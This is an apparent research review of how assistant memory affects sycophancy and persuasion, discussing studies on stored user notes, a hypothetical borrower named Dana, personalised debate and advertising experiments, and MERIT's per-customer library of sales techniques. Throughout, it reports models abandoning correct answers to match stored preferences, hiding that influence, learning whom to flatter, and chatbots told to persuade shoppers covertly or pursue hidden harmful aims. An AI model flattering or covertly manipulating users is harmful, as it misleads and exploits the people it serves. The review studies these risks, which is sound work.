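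Summaries worked best, probably because they recorded what each side had argued. But the researchers' version had no way to update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over months of use. With summaries, GPT-5.2 was still about twice as sycophantic on moral questions as with the full conversation.

Removing only the harmful notes would be harder. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict when memory would make a model abandon a correct answer, using the question, the notes or both. Most of the classifiers did poorly, but they were trained on only a few hundred questions and might do better with more data.

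The exact figures for Mem0 may be out of date, because the tests took place in March 2026. According to Mem0, its old system often ignored what the assistant said, and the new one gives the assistant's statements equal weight. The company's example is a flight booking, so it is unclear how well the new system preserves corrections. The new system also keeps old and new facts side by side, which could make a user's retraction less effective than it was in Writer's tests.

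### Preferences presented as personalisation

Memory can mislead a model without extraction. Ready-made profiles raised inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, and another team at Writer found larger effects in financial work. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about company filings. For each question, they generated a belief, preference or past habit of the user that pointed away from the correct answer. They either put this information in the prompt or had a simulated memory tool return it.

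On one set of questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 percent to 49 percent when the preferences were in the prompt and to 79 percent when they came from the tool. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83 percent to 24 percent with the prompt and 39 percent with the tool. Both models scored 83 percent with neutral text, so the content of the preferences mattered, not just the extra text. But on a harder set, where models had to find documents themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same with preferences in the prompt (66 percent) as without them (65 percent).

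When the tool supplied the preferences on the harder questions, four of the eight models did not acknowledge the influence of those preferences in at least 95 percent of their wrong answers, so a user would have had little warning of the error. Using another model to filter out biased preferences helped only partly, raising accuracy on the first set from 49 to 67 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 24 to 61 percent for Gemini.

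GPT-5.2 hardly gave in when users openly disagreed with it. Its accuracy on the first set was 91 percent after a user rejected its answer and 87 percent after a user proposed a different one. Open disagreement clearly shows what someone wants to hear, so a model that followed stored preferences only to please people should probably have given in here too. But OpenAI may have trained it specifically to keep its answers when users argue. Some stored preferences could also work as instructions. For example, an analyst who always leaves one-off costs out of profit would expect a different profit figure.

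Xiang and colleagues' results also suggest that extraction is only part of the problem. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 18.7 percent without memory to 32.7 percent when it was given the full dialogue instead of extracted notes. With Mem0's notes the rate was 32.5 percent, but it reached 40 percent with two other systems and 42.7 percent with a third. In tests of three memory systems with a smaller model, 61 to 62 percent of errors occurred after the software had retrieved the relevant memory. Better notes would therefore not solve the problem if models still gave them too much weight.

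### Telling lossy notes from learned targeting

Both explanations can predict the same bad answer to Dana's question. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary what she claimed independently of how she would rate the answer.

Suppose again that 11 percent is high. Dana's notes either include or omit her claim that it is normal. They also describe her either as someone who dislikes correction and would give reassurance a good rating, or as someone who is grateful when others catch her mistakes. The table shows invented predictions for how often the model would call the rate reasonable.

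| Claim in the notes? | Dana's attitude to correction | If lossy notes are the cause | If targeting is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Dislikes it | 45% | 45% |
| Yes | Welcomes it | 45% | 5% |
| No | Dislikes it | 5% | 45% |
| No | Welcomes it | 5% | 5% |

The two explanations predict different behavior when Dana has made the false claim but welcomes correction. If lossy notes are the cause, the model will often repeat her claim, even though she would rate that answer poorly. If the model has learned targeting, it will usually tell her the truth. The predictions also differ when she has made no claim but dislikes correction. The notes then contain no false statement for the model to copy, but a model that has learned targeting still has a reason to reassure her.

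Real results could show effects from both causes. If the four rates were 60, 20, 10 and 5 percent, adding the claim would raise false reassurance by 50 points when Dana dislikes correction and by 15 when she welcomes it. The model would get the mistake from the claim, and Dana's attitude would affect whether the model corrected it.

People usually like to hear that they are right, so a model could treat any stated belief as a sign of what will please the user. Researchers could get around this by testing a false belief that the user would be glad to give up. Suppose 11 percent is a fair rate for Dana's loan, but her relatives have convinced her that it is ruinous. A model that relies too heavily on her notes would tell her to turn down the loan, while one trying to please her would tell her the rate is fair. If the model tells her to turn it down, a habit of pleasing people would be a poor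 explanation, because that answer would disappoint her.

If the answers did depend on Dana's attitude, researchers would still need to compare the model before and after training on ratings, as they would with the profile-swap test.

No published experiment appears to have run this full comparison with stored notes. The closest is in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, where Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions the models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from a seemingly credible source, such as an expert.

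The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Who would see the answer made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false claim, which suggests that they were treating the claim as evidence rather than mainly trying to win approval. But in both cases the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user. The test also covered only factual questions and did not vary how the user would react to correction.

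Telling a model that Dana will rate its answer may not be a good test either. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may disbelieve a statement about what its grader rewards, or recognise it as part of a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Under their two-copy method, researchers would instead use invented documents to teach one copy of the model that users reward reassurance and the other that users reward correction. They would then give both copies the same notes about Dana. If both repeated her false claim equally often, the notes would be the more likely cause.

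Notes that leave out information could also help a model learn which users it can flatter or mislead. A bad note can cause the model to give false reassurance that it would otherwise never have given. If users who dislike correction give those answers a thumbs-up, and the company trains on the ratings and the notes together, the model could learn to repeat a mistake that began in the memory software.

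## Does knowing a person make an assistant more persuasive?

In most large experiments with people, giving a language model information about the person it was trying to persuade made it slightly more persuasive or made no clear difference. Some smaller experiments suggest a larger effect. In all of them, researchers told the model which view or product to argue for, so the experiments tested persuasion, which is harder than agreeing with the user. The results matter to the dispute because a profile is more useful to a manipulator if it helps change what people believe or do.

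### Debates with and without personal facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

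Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Compared with a human opponent who had no personal facts about the participant, GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81 percent. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 22 percent, which was not statistically significant.

The effect of the facts can be estimated by comparing the two versions of GPT-4. The ratio of their odds is 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by roughly 49 percent. The paper first reported this difference as significant, but in September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase (p = 0.07). Only 150 people debated each version, so the data are compatible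 with a large benefit from the facts and with none.

Some arguments about memory rely on the original version. Ireri, for example, cited the debates in 2025 as evidence that personal information significantly increases agreement. The same article describes an unpublished experiment in which University of Zurich researchers used AI to infer Reddit users' age, politics and other traits from their posts and write replies tailored to those traits. According to the preliminary results, the tailored replies were up to six times as persuasive as replies written by people, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using an AI writer. The Reddit users had not known they were in an experiment, and after they objected, the researchers did not pursue publication.

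### One message, tailored or not

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write thousands of messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some messages were tailored to the participant's real traits and some to incorrect ones. For a third group, GPT-4 wrote the best message it could without personal information. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people's opinions compared with a control group.

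| Issue | Correct traits | Wrong traits | No traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, tailored messages did no better than untailored ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Each extra trait used for tailoring added 0.13 points, which was not significant, and messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

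Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument on an issue may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also represent the views of particular groups crudely. If it wrote to Dana as if she were a typical nurse, it might appeal to a loyalty to the profession that she no longer feels.

Teeny and Matz objected to treating this as proof that personalisation fails. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the result was not conclusive. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

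### Small gains in a much larger experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that models were slightly more persuasive when they had information about the person. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. In the main conditions, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

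The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways. The simplest was to include the participant's initial rating, and their explanation of it, in the prompt. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations together with demographic and political facts about the participants. They also trained a reward model to predict which reply would persuade a particular person, then used it to choose among candidate replies.

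Across all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made a bigger difference, raising the average shift in opinion from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The personalised reward model is most relevant to the concern about training, because it scored replies by their expected effect on a particular person. But it only selected from replies the language model had already written. Training the language model on the same scores for a long time could have a larger effect.

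In a smaller set of experiments on controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*).

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

People ask an assistant for advice more often than for a political debate, and they don't expect it to have an aim of its own. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied this situation with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose a question about their career, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

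In some conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as encouraging emotional dependence, overwork or spending on sponsored products. In others, the hidden aim was helpful, such as encouraging the user to rest or seek support from friends. The remaining conversations had no hidden aim. Half of the participants talked to a version with a profile of their background, values and personality.

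When GPT-4o had a harmful aim, people's beliefs moved towards it by 9.70 points on a 100-point scale without a profile and 10.38 points with one. When the aim was helpful, their beliefs barely moved, perhaps because they already agreed with what GPT-4o was promoting. The result therefore doesn't show that harmful advice is naturally more convincing than good advice.

The profile added 0.68 points, which was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 170 people, and their responses varied widely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +5 points, so the experiment does not rule out that a profile makes harmful persuasion about 50 percent stronger.

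Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict how much each person's belief would change, given the conversation and the person's initial rating. The predictions were moderately accurate. Adding demographic facts and personality scores made little difference for three of the models. It clearly helped only DeepSeek-V3.1, raising the correlation between predicted and actual changes from 0.38 to 0.42.

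### Memory that builds up over days

A survey taken just before a conversation is a poor substitute for memory. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing memory itself. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had neither. The Google DeepMind researchers did not tell the chatbot to persuade anyone, so the study tested whether personalisation by itself makes people rely on the chatbot more.

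Memory mostly did not make the chatbot more persuasive. People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, whether or not it remembered them. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to think of new uses for a household object and offered them suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. They did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers had not corrected it for the number of comparisons they made.

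After the first day, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. One of the personalised kinds had nothing in memory yet, so memory cannot explain the result for that group. Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions to personalise may be responsible.

In another exploratory result, the number of personal details people shared with the chatbot rose over the five days in every group, but it rose faster when the chatbot had memory. If this replicates, memory could help an assistant collect material for later persuasion even when memory has little effect on any one conversation.

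The summaries still came from conversations the researchers had arranged. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment with memories from ordinary use. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five American states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told whether memory was on.

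With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a choice outright, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary and do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Since the answers moved towards views people probably held already, they seem more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them.

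### Why the experiments disagree

Ireri's explanation is that the experiments used too little information, and that the details people share with an assistant would make persuasion stronger. This has some merit. Dana's age and political party give only a rough idea of what she thinks about a loan, whereas a note that she is tired of her relatives' doubts records something she said. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports that about 84 percent of the ChatGPT memory entries in the study described earlier could be traced directly to users' words.

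So far, though, giving an assistant richer information about a person has not clearly made it more persuasive. Adding people's own explanations of their political views increased persuasion by less than a point, and a profile of values and personality made no clear difference to the effect of everyday advice. None of these profiles contained months of notes about someone's worries and plans, so Ireri's explanation remains possible.

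Conversation may also reduce the value of a profile. If Dana says she is worried about repayments, the model can respond to that worry without any notes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in single messages. But this can't fully explain why tailoring failed to help, because it also failed when GPT-4 wrote only one message and the profile was all it knew about the reader.

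The topic probably matters too. Many people have heard the main political arguments before, and a good argument about NATO doesn't depend on the listener's savings, whereas good advice about a loan does. A profile should therefore have had a better chance of helping in the experiment on everyday advice, but that experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

Results also depend on what researchers count as persuasion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total and finds that messages matched to a person's psychological profile had more influence than generic ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the measures included how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they would pay or donate. A message can seem more persuasive because it sounds familiar, without changing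 anyone's view of a policy.

An assistant needs to know much less about a person to flatter her than to persuade her. To persuade Dana to stay in nursing, it would have to find an argument that overcomes her reasons for leaving, but to flatter her, it only has to work out that she wants to hear good things about the bakery. The small effects in these experiments are evidence against the idea that memory lets an assistant talk people into almost anything, but much weaker evidence about whether ratings can teach it whom to flatter.

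### Keeping a record of what persuades each customer

Most assistants' notes describe the user. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also records which sales techniques have worked on each person and why. The researchers tested it on motor insurance renewals with 60 simulated customers, who differed in attitude, personality and income. Between renewals, a customer might have an accident, marry or lose a job. The test data contain 643 conversations set between 2015 and 2025. Language models wrote most of them, and people wrote some of the customers' lines.

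For each customer and year, MERIT stores a summary of the conversation, a record of the bargaining, and estimates of things such as trust and sensitivity to price. It updates trust gradually:

new trust = γ × old trust + (1 − γ) × latest signal.

If γ is 0.8, old trust is 0.5 and the latest signal is 1, the new value is 0.6. The system also keeps a weight for each technique, such as appealing to logic, emotion or the insurer's reputation. A technique gains weight when the customer has recently seemed more willing to buy, even if something else caused the change.

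A separate step produces the explanations of why a technique worked. For each turn in the earliest 80 percent of a customer's conversations, the model writes three possible replies. GPT-5 scores them for persuasiveness and explains why the best one works. MERIT stores the best reply and its explanation in a library for that customer. In a later conversation, MERIT retrieves the eight most relevant explanations and adds them to the prompt along with its other notes, without changing the model's weights.

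Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated how persuasive the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model that wrote the replies | No added memory | Best alternative method | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.52 | 4.68 | 4.74 |

With GLM-5.1, the stronger model, the best alternative to MERIT just kept an updated summary of past conversations, and it achieved nearly all of MERIT's improvement. A detailed record of sales techniques may therefore add little when a capable model already has a good summary.

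When the researchers removed the library or any one type of memory from the Qwen version, its score fell to between 2.2 and 2.6. They conclude that every part is essential. But Qwen scored higher with no added memory, which is odd if the remaining notes were useful. The system may depend heavily on how its parts fit together in the prompt.

Human judges also preferred MERIT. When they compared it with the summary method on Qwen, they thought it made more progress towards a sale in 51 of 75 conversations and less in 15. But the customers were simulated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote their replies and gave the persuasiveness scores. The results show that a model can use such records to write replies that look more persuasive, but not whether those replies would sell more insurance.

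### When an operator chooses the goal

An operator is a business that builds a service on a language model and writes its instructions. With a system like MERIT, the operator sets the goal, and the model draws on its memory for ways to achieve it. The model can therefore manipulate people even if its training never rewarded manipulation.

Suppose a lender runs the assistant that Dana uses and tells it to sell the 11 percent loan. In one conversation, she stops asking about other lenders after the assistant mentions her September opening date. The system records that deadlines work on her, and the assistant brings up September again the next time she hesitates. Changing how the company collects ratings would not prevent this, because the assistant didn't learn the tactic from ratings. The model would have to refuse such instructions, or rules would have to limit what operators may ask for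 and what the software may record.

Current models follow instructions to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

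| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

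The results did not differ significantly between the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 22 percent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, so customer complaints would be an unreliable way to detect such persuasion.

An operator can have a large effect on a low-stakes choice without a detailed profile of the user. The researchers did not vary how much the chatbots knew about the shoppers, so the experiment does not show how much memory would add. A choice between unfamiliar books is also easier to influence than a political opinion or a decision about a loan.

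### Advertising and conversation data

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro expect advertising to attract AI companies because models are expensive to train and run. They report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI services, although chat advertising had earlier been described within the industry as a "last resort". Earlier, in May 2025, the Greek news site Alphafreepress.gr reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2025) that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken of a big opportunity to put product suggestions and advertisements in the company's chatbot. OpenAI had improved shopping in ChatGPT at about the same time, but said that it did not then include affiliate links.

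A company could use conversations for advertising in two ways. It could notice that Dana is opening a bakery and show her an oven advertisement beside an honest answer. That raises privacy questions but doesn't change the advice. Or it could give the model her notes and tell it to recommend a sponsor's oven in the answer, which would be closer to the bookshop experiment. Evidence that a company shows sponsored content, or even selects advertisements from chats, does not establish that its assistant uses people's notes to argue for a sponsor.

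### What an average can hide

The worry about memory often concerns a small number of vulnerable people, and the experiments mostly report averages. Suppose personalisation makes a model 20 points more persuasive with 2 percent of people and has no effect on everyone else. The average gain is

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4 points.

This is almost exactly the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured. Their average would be the same whether personalisation had a tiny effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. There is no particular reason to think the second happened, but the average can't rule it out.

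Looking at how widely the results vary would not help much. In the experiment on everyday advice, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the extra 20 points for 2 percent of people were unrelated to the other differences between them, the standard deviation would become

√(22² + 0.02 × 0.98 × 20²) ≈ 22.2,

which is too small a change to notice.

Researchers could easily detect the effect if they knew which people were vulnerable. Assuming the same standard deviation, a study comparing 19 vulnerable people who talked to a personalised model with 19 who talked to an ordinary one would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference. But researchers would have to screen about 1,900 people to find those 38, using a test that reliably identified who was vulnerable.

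Broad categories are unlikely to be enough to identify who is most susceptible to tailored messages. Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailoring did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people, but with so many comparisons this could be due to chance. Someone's vulnerability may also depend on a recent bereavement or a debt, which a demographic survey would miss but an assistant's notes might record.

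Ethics limits what researchers can test on such people. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes situations, including self-harm and severe coercion, and warn that they may have underestimated how strong manipulation can be when the consequences are serious.
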